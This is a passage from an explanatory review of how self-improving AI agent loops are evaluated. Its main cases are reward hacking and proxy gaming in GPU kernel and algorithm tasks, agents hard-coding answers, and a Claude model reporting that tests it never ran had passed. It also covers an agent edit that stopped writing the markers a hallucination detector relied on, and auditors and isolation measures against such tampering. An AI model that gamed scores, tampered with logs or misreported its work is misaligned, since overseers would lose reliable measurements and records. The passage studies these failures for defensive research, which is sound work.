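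The parts of the gain add up to the total whatever the two middle scores are, so the sum can't show that the parts are labeled correctly. Whether they are depends on how well the two extra harnesses are built. In the experiments, an AI agent proposed how to match the compute and which harness components to disable, and a human reviewer checked both.

One real case involved Qwen3-4B and 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The loop's harness warned the agent when an editing command had changed no file, which is useful in any repository. It also warned that a patch was too large once it added 12 lines or deleted 8, because the solutions among the search tasks were short. The whole gain was 13 tasks, and disabling the size rule reduced it by 3 (23%). The final harness used 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, and giving the original three attempts at each task instead of two recovered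 another 3 tasks (23%). The remaining 7 (54%) were attributed to $G$.

### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and editing method. In 21 of them, the gain on the search tasks was statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and added computing for 14%, and the two together made up more than half of it in 14 cases. Averaging the published shares by benchmark shows how much the answer varies:

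| Benchmark | Significant cases | Added computing ($T$) | Overfitting ($O$) | Remainder ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 6% | 5% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54% is therefore not a general rate of overfitting. ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 cases, and both contain regular patterns that a harness can exploit. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option saying that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was right all 21 times, and all three editing methods found this pattern.

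The method also revealed overfitting that testing on held-out tasks had not. In one ALFWorld run, the harness for a small Qwen model grew from 66 lines to 503 and stopped calling the model. It chose every action from fixed rules and a table of where objects are usually found. It still succeeded in 93.3% of the held-out games, because the same rules and object names applied there.

### Why overfitting is a lower bound

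$O$ counts only the shortcuts that the audit finds and can disable without breaking anything else. A shortcut that the audit misses stays in the neutralised harness and raises its score, which makes $O$ too small and $G$ too large. Ding and colleagues therefore treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ as an upper bound on improvement that generalises.

These bounds assume the audit's labels are correct. Some rules fit a benchmark and are also useful elsewhere. For example, the ALFWorld table includes a rule to look for a mug near the coffee machine, which is good advice in many kitchens. If the audit disables such a rule, $O$ includes some real improvement.

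The order of the steps also affects how the gain is divided. The method adds computing to the original harness first and removes the shortcuts from the final harness last. Suppose a useful edit and the extra attempts would each solve the same 6 tasks. The method then credits all 6 to $T$ and none to $G$, although the edit alone would have solved them with less computing. This is the same redundancy problem that ablation has, so $G$ is best read as the improvement that remains at the larger budget.

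A large $G$ doesn't prove improvement either. Two of the SWE-bench harnesses had a $G$ of 100% but did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Their measured gains had been only 4 and 6 tasks out of 48. Because no shortcut was found and there was no added computing to subtract, the whole gain was counted in $G$, including any part due to luck.

### A checklist for ablation

Each item in this list removes one alternative explanation for a measured effect:

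| Practice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Change one edit at a time | Crediting a useless edit with the gain from another |
| Give both versions the same calls, tokens and time | Crediting the edit for extra attempts |
| Use the same tasks, model and settings | Mistaking easier tasks or a better-suited model for a better harness |
| Repeat the runs | Mistaking luck for an effect |
| Start each run from the same clean memory and files | Letting what one run stored help or harm the next |
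| Confirm that the edited code ran | Crediting code that did nothing |

The model belongs on the list because an edit that helps one model can harm another. In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash reasoned too little on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. A setting that made it reason more raised its score by 15.3 points. A large Qwen model tended to reason for too long, and when they added a change in the same direction to a harness that a loop had built for it, the score fell by 15.7 points.

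When an agent has memory, removing an edit for a fair test also means removing whatever the agent stored because of it, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an edit makes the agent save useful lessons. If a team removes the edit but keeps the lessons, the score will barely change and the edit will look useless.

*HarnessBank* automates the last check. Each edit comes with a statement of when it should act, and its code sends a signal whenever the edit acts. If the signal never appears during the test, the system rejects the edit as inert. An edit that runs must then beat the incumbent by at least 1.96 standard errors in a paired test on the same tasks.

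One of the paper's results shows why the check is necessary. Luo and colleagues moved an edit from a Qwen model to Gemini. The edit was meant to rescue the agent after it used up its budget on reasoning. Gemini didn't have that problem, so the rescue never ran, but the score still fell 1.5 points, probably by chance. Without the check, the edit would have looked slightly harmful, or useful if chance had raised the score instead.

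In another experiment, the researchers dropped the paired test on Terminal-Bench 2. Two useless edits then entered the archive, including one that had never run and that the check for inert edits should have caught. The final score didn't drop, because the loop still selected the same best harness. But the loop also kept recording progress that wasn't there and wasted search by running to the limit of 20 rounds, while the full system stopped after 10.

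This check is weak because one signal in the whole test is enough to pass. An edit that ran on one task could still get credit for gains on 20 others. Comparing the tasks where the edit ran with those where it didn't would be more informative, since a gain concentrated in the second group can't come from the edit. The check is also of little use for prompt changes, because the model receives the new instruction on every call, whether or not it follows it.

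Careful ablation is expensive. Testing each of the five MapGPT edits three times on 216 episodes took 3,240 episodes, slightly more than the 3,042 that KDLoop used for its entire MapGPT search. A team could save money by ablating only the harness it plans to deploy. It may also be able to reuse the results, since more than 75% of the edits overlapped between runs when Zhou, Lin and colleagues repeated three of their searches from scratch.

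## What happens when the score measures less than the goal?

Ablation can identify which edit raised a score, but the higher score may mean little if the evaluator omits part of what the builders want. An edit that exploits this omission is proxy gaming rather than tampering, because the evaluator still runs as written.

### Two C compilers

Proxy gaming is easy to confuse with overfitting. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a specification and some visible tests, asked them to build large programs, and then ran hidden tests. In one run of the C compiler task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to a stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler, but it kept the table because the compiler passed only 53% of the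 visible tests.

The table is a case of overfitting, and a few new C programs are enough to expose it. Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision, had a subtler problem. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs but passed 83.3% of the 299 hidden tests in SpecBench. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so another 900 programs of the same kind would not have revealed the fault.

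Held-out tasks from the same benchmark have the same limitation. The rule-based ALFWorld harness showed this, and *Bad Genius* (2026) warns of it for harness loops in general.

Adding the missing kind of test doesn't always narrow the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on the same code.

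### When the agent writes its own tests

Builders often can't write a complete set of tests in advance, so they may let the agent write and update them. Guo, Cao and colleagues studied this arrangement with Atari games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026). In each of ten rounds, a language model edited both a game-playing program and the tests used to evaluate it.

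Guo and colleagues compared the agent's self-score with the program's deployment result. The self-score, from 0 to 1, is typically the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes. The deployment result is the program's average game score over 30 complete episodes that the agent never sees. The game also responds differently in these episodes, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. The researchers call the mismatch between a high self-score and a poor deployment result the verifier–deployment gap. The two measures use different units, so the gap can't be calculated by subtracting one from the other.

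Across seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 final programs scored below the reference for random play. GPT-5.5 had a self-score of 1.00 in every game, but its programs averaged 7.4 points in Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5, lost every point in Pong and scored zero in Seaquest. Six of the 15 programs below the random reference lost 21–0 in Pong. That is barely worse than random play, but the tests should not have given these programs scores of 0.83 or more.

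Some agents never found a good program, while others found one but lost it in later edits. In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the deployment result reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Close to 100% of the agent's own tests passed throughout.

Making the tests stricter didn't solve this. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another that required the program to beat a trivial baseline. With each rule, four of six models did worse on Breakout than with no rule. An agent that misunderstands how the ball moves can build the same mistake into both the program and the tests, and stricter tests will then enforce it. Changing the tests also makes scores hard to compare between rounds. As *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes, a higher score may reflect a different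 standard instead of a better candidate.

There is a mathematical limit to what a gate can do with the agent's own evidence. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the gate rejects a candidate that did no harm, and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts one that did. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ describe the evidence visible to the agent after a harmless and a harmful edit. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one observation. If it is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The limit matters only when harmful and harmless edits look alike to the agent, and it doesn't say how often that happens.

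### An audit outside the agent's control

Guo and colleagues' solution is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but a hidden audit decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The audit plays both versions on fixed instances that appear neither in the agent's tests nor in the final deployment measurement. If the incumbent averages $b$ and the candidate averages $c$, SEAL accepts the candidate when

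$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|).$$

SEAL uses a non-regression rule, so a candidate doesn't have to improve on the incumbent. If the incumbent averages 14 points, $\rho$ is 0.1 and $\delta_{\min}$ is 0.5, SEAL accepts any candidate that averages at least 12.6. The agent learns only whether the candidate passed. After a rejection, the system keeps the previous program and tests.

Allowing small losses avoids rejecting an edit because of noise, but the losses can build up. Five accepted edits that each lowered the score by 10% would take the program from 14 points to 8.3. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version as well as the current one would limit the decline.

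The table shows the average deployment result on Breakout over three runs.

| Model | No gate | Tests may only get stricter | Gate uses the agent's tests | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
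| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL had the highest average for every model, though it tied for first on one. The result for any one model is unreliable, since Doubao's best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart, but the agreement across six models is stronger evidence. Showing the agent the audit scores lowered the average for five models, though usually by less than the variation between runs.

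The experiments had too few runs to establish how much of the benefit comes from the audit being outside the agent's control. In a smaller comparison of four models, where every run used the same number of proposals, the average was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of SEAL's advantage over no gate therefore came from having any gate that could reject an edit and keep the incumbent. The runs in the table, which didn't all use the same number of proposals, suggest instead that most of the advantage came from the outside audit, because the agent's own tests were no better on average than having no gate.

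SEAL improved the result in nine of twelve comparisons on three other games, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. The programs often still played poorly. GPT-5.5's average Pong score, for example, rose from −21 to −6, which is a clear loss.

The audit also requires the system to run extra hidden episodes of both versions every round, and someone has to write the audit and keep it secret. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted two early versions and then rejected 19 candidates in a row. The rejections look justified, because those candidates scored 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit and the incumbent scored at least 12.7. However, the second acceptance was a mistake, because the deployment result fell from 17.6 to 13.8 even though the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2.

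An audit can therefore cause errors at the gate just as a visible test can, although the agent has less opportunity to exploit it. Audits are also unusually easy to build for Atari games, because the games provide a score. For an agent that writes reports or maintains software, builders would first need a better measure of success than the one they already use.

### Fast kernels and slow training

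*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper by Zhao and colleagues at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, reports how often an easily computed score rises while a more realistic one does not. They used Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5, and ran each search for 100 steps.

In 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that does one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran alone. The researchers then used the kernel in training a complete model and measured the speed of the whole process. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but training failed or didn't speed up. The agent could cause this by disabling gradients, which training needs, or by writing a kernel that works only for the input sizes in the test.

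In ten other tasks, the agent improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw scores on a few instances, but the hidden score came from the full set. The researchers describe a failure on these tasks as overfitting, so only the kernel results bear directly on proxy gaming.

Across all models and configurations, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations counted as reward hacking. With more search, the gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

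The kernel figure is a rate of disappointing results, not all of which involve an exploit. If an operation takes 1% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast, training speeds up by only about 0.5%. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that improvement, and a kernel with no exploit would then count as a hack. A team that wants faster training would still have gained almost nothing, but it would need a different remedy than it would for an exploit.

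Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents could catch their own reward hacking. They compared a baseline with four configurations in which the model checked its search history for signs of gaming and used any warnings in later edits. The figures are the shares of results that counted as reward hacking.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
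| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each improvement cut the kernel rate by 19 points and raised the algorithm rate by 21. Random reviews also helped at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, for no obvious reason. A team couldn't choose a setting from these results and expect it to work on a new task. The reviews didn't change the score or the gate, so a gamed solution still won if the agent didn't recognise it as gamed.

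### Recitations with known answers

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a similar loop on a real app for people memorising the Quran. The agent had to write a program that takes an error-prone speech transcript, identifies the verses, divides the words among them, and rejects recordings that aren't recitations. The score added the error rates for these three jobs, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

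Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to an hour. The loop scored every version on the same 258 recordings. Its failure reports printed the correct verses, and the instructions didn't forbid memorising them. Codex's programs scored better, averaging 0.007 against 0.078 for Claude's. But each of Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. After 13 experiments, when Claude's runs had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained most of its final advantage later.

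In a second study, the researchers kept 107 recordings out of the loop as a hidden test, told both agents about the test, removed the correct answers from failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared, but it's unclear which change was responsible because the researchers made all four together.

After the first study, the researchers expected that Codex's solution would not transfer to new recordings. But its method for finding and dividing verses transferred better than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. This shows that an agent that games one score can still write a general solution when gaming no longer raises its score. These were new programs without memorised answers, so the programs from the first study might still have failed to transfer.

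On the full score, Claude was ahead, 0.121 to 0.251, because one Codex program accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so one mistake added 0.5. This also affects the study's most striking practical result, an almost tenfold difference between the best new program, which scored 0.079, and the hand-built one it replaced, which scored 0.760. The old program had also misjudged one of those two recordings, and without that part of the score the difference is about threefold.

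The agents also found information that the researchers hadn't meant to share. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read earlier logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude runs twice saved advice for "future runs on this repo" in long-term memory, although no later run picked it up. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and drew five design rules from their experience:

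1. Score the final program on data that the loop never touches, and report how far this score differs from the development score.
2. Leave correct answers out of failure reports.
3. Give each run a fresh copy of the project without shared history, old logs or test data, instead of telling the agent not to look.
4. Check the agent's memory and settings for information that could pass between runs.
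5. Report each part of the score separately, and record hypotheses before the experiment.

Each rule responds to something that went wrong, but the researchers didn't test the rules one at a time. The first four mainly prevent memorisation and leaks. Separate scores would have made the effect of the two non-recitations obvious, but they can't reveal a problem that no part of the score measures. For example, this score uses only transcripts, so it can't detect a mispronounced word, no matter how many recordings the researchers hold out.

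### From products to agents

The kernel and recitation loops edit a product rather than the agent. The game-playing loop is closer to self-editing because the agent rewrites the tests used to judge its work, but the instructions for writing edits stay the same.

A narrow score is also likely to misdirect a loop that edits an agent, but the 73.8% rate probably won't apply there because it depends on the kernel tasks and on how the researchers defined a hack. Memorising single answers also raises the score less when an edit has to help across many tasks, although a harness can still exploit a pattern that all the tasks share.

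*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its loop, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent. The agent sees a public score while working on a task, but the gate selects versions of the agent by a private score on data the agent never sees. About a quarter of the working versions that the gate rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a gate using that score would have favored them.

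The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on kernel tasks that hadn't been used in the selection. The starting agent gamed 55% of them, a later version 39% and the final version 32%. This suggests that self-editing doesn't have to make gaming worse if the gate uses a better measure than the one the agent sees. The evidence is limited, because the total drop is about nine of 38 test cases in one lineage, and the researchers didn't identify which edits caused it. These rates aren't comparable with those in the workshop paper, because the researchers counted a kernel as a hack if less than half of its speedup survived in training.

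Self-editing agents also have a proxy problem that product loops don't. Their builders may want an agent that gets better at improving itself, but the gate usually measures only how well it does its tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that an agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the versions it produces. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this gap by letting an improved AIDE² agent run the loop in place of the human-designed one. Over three runs each, final scores averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent was better at several kinds of research task, but the test didn't show that it was better at improving agents.

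## What happens when the loop can change how it is scored?

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have used tools they had never called. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would write out a command and its output as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests it had never run had passed in 0.001 seconds, and it explained what each one verified.

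Zhang and colleagues ran the loop on this problem for 150 iterations, scoring each version on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding hallucinated tool calls. If it had none, it could earn a second point for using tools in every model call, so a perfect average was 2.0. To detect hallucinations, the researchers had the harness write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

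One version scored 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped logging the markers the detector looked for, so the hallucinations continued undetected. Another version scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem.

Two precautions had failed to stop this. The instructions told the agent not to change the markers, and Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from it. The agent hacked in this way less often when it couldn't read the code. But the detector relied on a log written by the agent's own code, so the agent could still change the result without touching the detector. Protecting a score therefore requires protecting everything the scoring code reads.

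The edit looks harmless, like something a programmer might write while tidying the code. It replaces the text markers with a structured record of the tool's name, input and result, and its comment describes a change of format. The score was false whether or not the model was trying to defeat the detector, and nothing in the edit shows whether it was.

Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers noticed the change because the system keeps a traceable record of every edit. The company adds that preventing such edits needs more work.

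### Five roles and seven obligations

In 2026, a research team examined whether edits like this one are common in self-improving agents. They called the problem harness tampering and classified each case in two ways.

One axis is the part of the loop the edit affects. An edit can change how versions are run, scored, selected, recorded or passed on to later versions. The other axis is which of seven obligations the edit violates. These include authorization (staying within what the agent is allowed to change), procedural integrity (following the agreed procedure), provenance (keeping results traceable to their origin), representational fidelity (making records match what happened) and completeness (leaving nothing required out). The marker edit changed how the system recorded its runs, and it violated at least authorization because the instructions had ruled it out.

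An edit can count as tampering even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone and the edit didn't raise its score. For example, if an agent stops logging failed commands to save space in its context, the edit counts because it leaves the record incomplete, even if the agent's score then falls. The number of tampering edits therefore doesn't measure how often agents try to cheat or how often scores are inflated.

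This broad definition is practical because an auditor can compare an edit with the loop's rules but usually can't establish why a model wrote it. However, the definition can also put a disabled safety check and a carelessly shortened log in the same total.

### Can a model find the bad edit?

To measure how well language models detect tampering, the team planted edits with known labels in changes that real self-improving agents had made. The edits came in matched pairs, one tampered and one benign. Software testers similarly insert known faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them.

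The team gave each auditor the complete change, including the planted edits, and the earlier version of every changed file. In the classification task, the auditor judged lines the team pointed out. In the localisation task, it had to find the tampered lines itself, which is closer to what an auditor would do in a working loop.

Claude Opus 5 was the best classifier, with 90.4% accuracy. The weakest of the eight prompted models reached 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The models differed more on localisation, where recall (the share of planted tampering that the auditor found) ranged from 24.8% to 86.7%. The table compares three auditors on localisation.

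| Auditor | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on the corpus | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to Sol, with high recall and a false-positive rate of about 10%. Luna found less, but its localisation run cost 3.2% as much as Sol's.

Training raised the small Qwen model's recall from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the trained model flagged benign edits almost as often as tampered ones. Flagging four out of five edits at random would do nearly as well, so the high recall is of little use. The team still suggests using the model for a first screening, where missing a bad edit is worse than raising a false alarm.

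A simple text classifier based on the words in an edit also did poorly. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 39.7%, while random guessing scored 51.0%. Tampering apparently has no distinctive vocabulary, which fits the marker case, where the edit read like routine maintenance.

All the auditors were better at detecting that something was wrong than at naming the affected role and the violated obligation. A person reviewing a flagged edit should therefore trust the flag more than the auditor's explanation.

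When tampering is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. If one edit in 50 were tampered with, Luna's rates would produce an average of 0.75 correct flags and 3.1 false ones per 50 edits, so only about a fifth of the flags would be right.

### Findings in five systems

The team then used Luna to audit the published records of five systems, one iteration at a time. Four of them improve agents: ADAS, AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and HyperAgents. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system. Its agents change the files and shared settings of their environment, but the system doesn't edit its own harness.

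| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Prominent role | Prominent obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running (42%) | Procedural integrity (41%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Scoring (59%) | Procedural integrity (50%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) | Representational fidelity (27%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running (41%) | – |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Scoring (38%) | Provenance (48%) |

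The percentages in the last two columns are shares of each system's findings. The totals range from 425 for HyperAgents to 17 for ScientistOne, so the percentages for systems with few findings are rough. ScientistOne's 41%, for example, is seven findings.

The marker case probably isn't among the DGM findings, because it came from a side experiment and the team audited only the main self-improvement runs. Zhang and colleagues had reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in those runs. This is compatible with the audit's findings, since an edit can break a rule about records without being malicious, but the difference shows how much a review's findings depend on what the reviewer is looking for.

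### How many findings could be false alarms?

The headline percentages are shares of iterations, whereas Luna's false-positive rate applies to single edits. An iteration that contains many edits gives Luna many chances to make a mistake. If Luna flags each benign edit with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others, the chance that it flags a clean iteration with $k$ edits is

$$f = 1 - (1 - 0.063)^k.$$

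For ten edits, that is about 48%. A loop that never tampered would appear to tamper in nearly half of its iterations.

Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, which pushes the count the other way. Suppose each tampered iteration contains one tampered edit alongside $k$ benign ones. Luna flags such an iteration unless it misses the bad edit and also makes no mistake on the others, so the chance is

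$$h = 1 - 0.251 \times 0.937^k.$$

If a share $p$ of iterations is truly tampered, Luna will flag a share $ph + (1-p)f$. Solving for $p$ gives the rates below.

| Benign edits per iteration | Clean iterations flagged | HyperAgents iterations truly tampered | DGM iterations truly tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 85% | 65% |
| 10 | 48% | 66% | 39% |
| 15 | 62% | 40% | 3% |
| 20 | 73% | 4% | 0% |

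If each iteration made five edits, the true rate of tampering in HyperAgents would be higher than the reported 73.6%, but if each made 20, almost every flagged iteration could be a false alarm. Unless the error rate on real edits is known, the reported rates could reflect anything from very common tampering to almost none.

AFlow provides a check on this model. With ten benign edits per iteration and a 6.3% false-positive rate, false positives alone would cause Luna to flag 48% of iterations, but it flagged only 18.3% of AFlow's. Either AFlow makes only about three edits per iteration, or Luna makes fewer mistakes on them. If AFlow does make fewer edits, the ranking of the five systems may partly reflect how much each one changes at a time.

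The distribution of the findings suggests that independent false alarms don't explain all of them. If such alarms had produced all of ADAS's 1.12 findings per iteration, some iterations would have had several and others none, and about 69% would have had at least one. Luna flagged 84.6%. For HyperAgents, the corresponding figures are 62% and 73.6%. The findings are spread more evenly than chance would produce, so they have some regular cause. It could be real tampering that recurs in most iterations, an ordinary feature of the system that Luna misreads every time, or a tendency to report one problem per change.

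### Why real edits may be easier or harder

Luna's error rate on real edits could be higher or lower than 6.3%. The planted benign edits were counterparts to tampered ones, so they probably touched the same sensitive code. Most real edits have nothing to do with scoring or logs and should be easier to clear. If Luna rarely flags edits such as a new file-viewing tool, it will make fewer mistakes than the calculation assumes.

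Other real edits are harder to label as legitimate or as tampering. A new rule that retries a failed test might be a sensible response to an unreliable test, or it might turn a fair measurement into the best of several attempts. The right label depends on what the loop's rules allow, and the code may not state those rules. Planted edits avoid this ambiguity because the team decided in advance which ones counted as tampering.

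Recall measured on planted tampering may not carry over to a working loop either, because the loop may tamper in ways that nobody thought to plant.

To see whether Luna's performance carried over to natural edits, the team inspected by hand a sample of the lines Luna had flagged during the evaluation. This check can reveal false alarms but not tampering that Luna missed. The published rates count every iteration Luna flagged, so they are best read as rates of suspected tampering.

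A stronger test would have people label a random sample of complete iterations, flagged and unflagged, without seeing Luna's verdicts. With 100 iterations, the estimated share of tampering would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish most rows in the table above.

### Findings that stay in the lineage

The team also traced the ancestry of each system's best agent. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. ADAS's published records lack the information needed to reconstruct a lineage. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some findings entered within the first ten iterations and remained until the end of runs lasting 80 to 100.

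If the findings are real, they are inherited defects, and longer runs give them more time to build up. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, so their low totals don't show that the totals would stay low over 100 iterations.

But persistence doesn't show that tampering helped these agents win. Three average DGM iterations contribute about 3.5 findings, as many as the final agents carried, so any lineage of a few generations would collect that many even if selection didn't favour them. False alarms accumulate in the same way as real faults. Showing that tampering helps agents pass the gate would require comparing the winning lineages with losing ones of the same length, or repairing the flagged code in a winning agent and rescoring it.

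### Scoring edits behind a fixed boundary

About 250 of the 425 findings in the HyperAgents profile concern scoring code, which is puzzling because Zhang and colleagues report that they kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach, partly to prevent gaming.

Both accounts could be right if the agents edited copies of scoring code that didn't determine the official score. The meta agent's starting instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. Documentation of unclear authorship on Mintlify describes a loop that copies most of the project, lets the meta agent change the copy, and passes the result to a scoring script. If the copy includes evaluation code that the official scoring never loads, editing that code would look like tampering but wouldn't affect selection. If the official scoring does load it, the boundary didn't fully protect the scoring from the agents.

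An auditor that reads only the edit and the affected files can't tell whether the edit inflated the scores. Rerunning the same saved agents with a clean copy of the evaluator would show this. If the new scores match the recorded ones within ordinary variation, the edits didn't inflate them. This test takes less work than arguing over each finding, though it doesn't detect edits that damage the records without changing the score.

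### Locking the evaluator and hiding the answers

Auditing finds tampering after it has happened, whereas isolation is meant to make it impossible, or at least ineffective. The agent should not have write access to the evaluator, its logs or the reference answers. It should not have read access to the answers either, because an agent that can read them can get a high score without altering anything.

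*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested these two restrictions separately. Its agents edit the code for three machine learning tasks rather than editing themselves. The tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The scoring script sits in the same folder as the code. One restriction takes the official score from a clean copy of the script kept elsewhere, so any changes the agents make to the script are ignored. The other blocks access to the test data during training.

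The researchers first ran scripted attacks that always tried both to alter the score and to read the test data. They then ran ordinary agents instructed only to improve the result. The outcomes were the same for both language models.

| Protection | Scripted attack on the score succeeds | Scripted reading of test data succeeds | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
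| Clean copy of the evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped only one of the two attacks. If a team locks its scoring code but leaves the answers in a readable folder, an agent can still read them. Among the ordinary agents, all the compromised runs came from changes to the scoring script, and none of these agents tried to read the test data.

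The 50% figure may reflect the mix of agent designs tested rather than how often agents tamper. Atinafu and Cohen pooled two designs with the same number of runs each, and the rate was 50% with both language models. That is the result they would get if one design always edited the scoring script and the other never did. The models were also small and old (TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5), and the study counted any change to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever its purpose.

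The zeros in the last row show only that the locks worked against the attacks they were built for, and other attacks might still succeed. Atinafu and Cohen note that their file monitoring can miss some reads, and they recommend enforcing the limits in the operating system. Their detector raised no false alarms in 960 control runs, but the control agent made no edits at all, so this is weak evidence that the detector wouldn't flag honest changes.

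### What isolation costs

When the agent made no changes, full protection added about 2% to the running time. With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added 25% to 31%, largely because these agents triggered more evaluations and each one needed a trusted check. That slowdown is noticeable in a long search, but it is a much smaller problem than meaningless scores.

Isolation could also stop a loop from finding a better way to score or select its versions. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this concern in *Hyperagents* by letting agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Over five runs of each setup, the average score on two kinds of test task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the fixed, hand-written one. The differences weren't statistically significant. The evidence is weak, but it gives no sign that locking the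 selection rule reduced performance.

Read access is harder to restrict, because a loop needs some information about its failures to improve. In the original DGM, the prompt for diagnosing a failed task included the benchmark's private tests for it, so the model planning the next edit could see tests that were hidden from the agent while it solved the task. The prompt included an instruction to propose improvements that weren't specific to one issue, but an instruction can't prevent the model from using what it sees in the tests. A safer design would describe how the attempt failed without revealing the tests, though the diagnosis would be less precise.

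### What still needs an auditor

Isolation works best against edits to scoring and selection, because a self-editing agent doesn't need write access to either. If the official evaluator always ran from a clean copy, the findings that concern scoring (59% for HyperAgents and 38% for AFlow) would be impossible or have no effect on the score.

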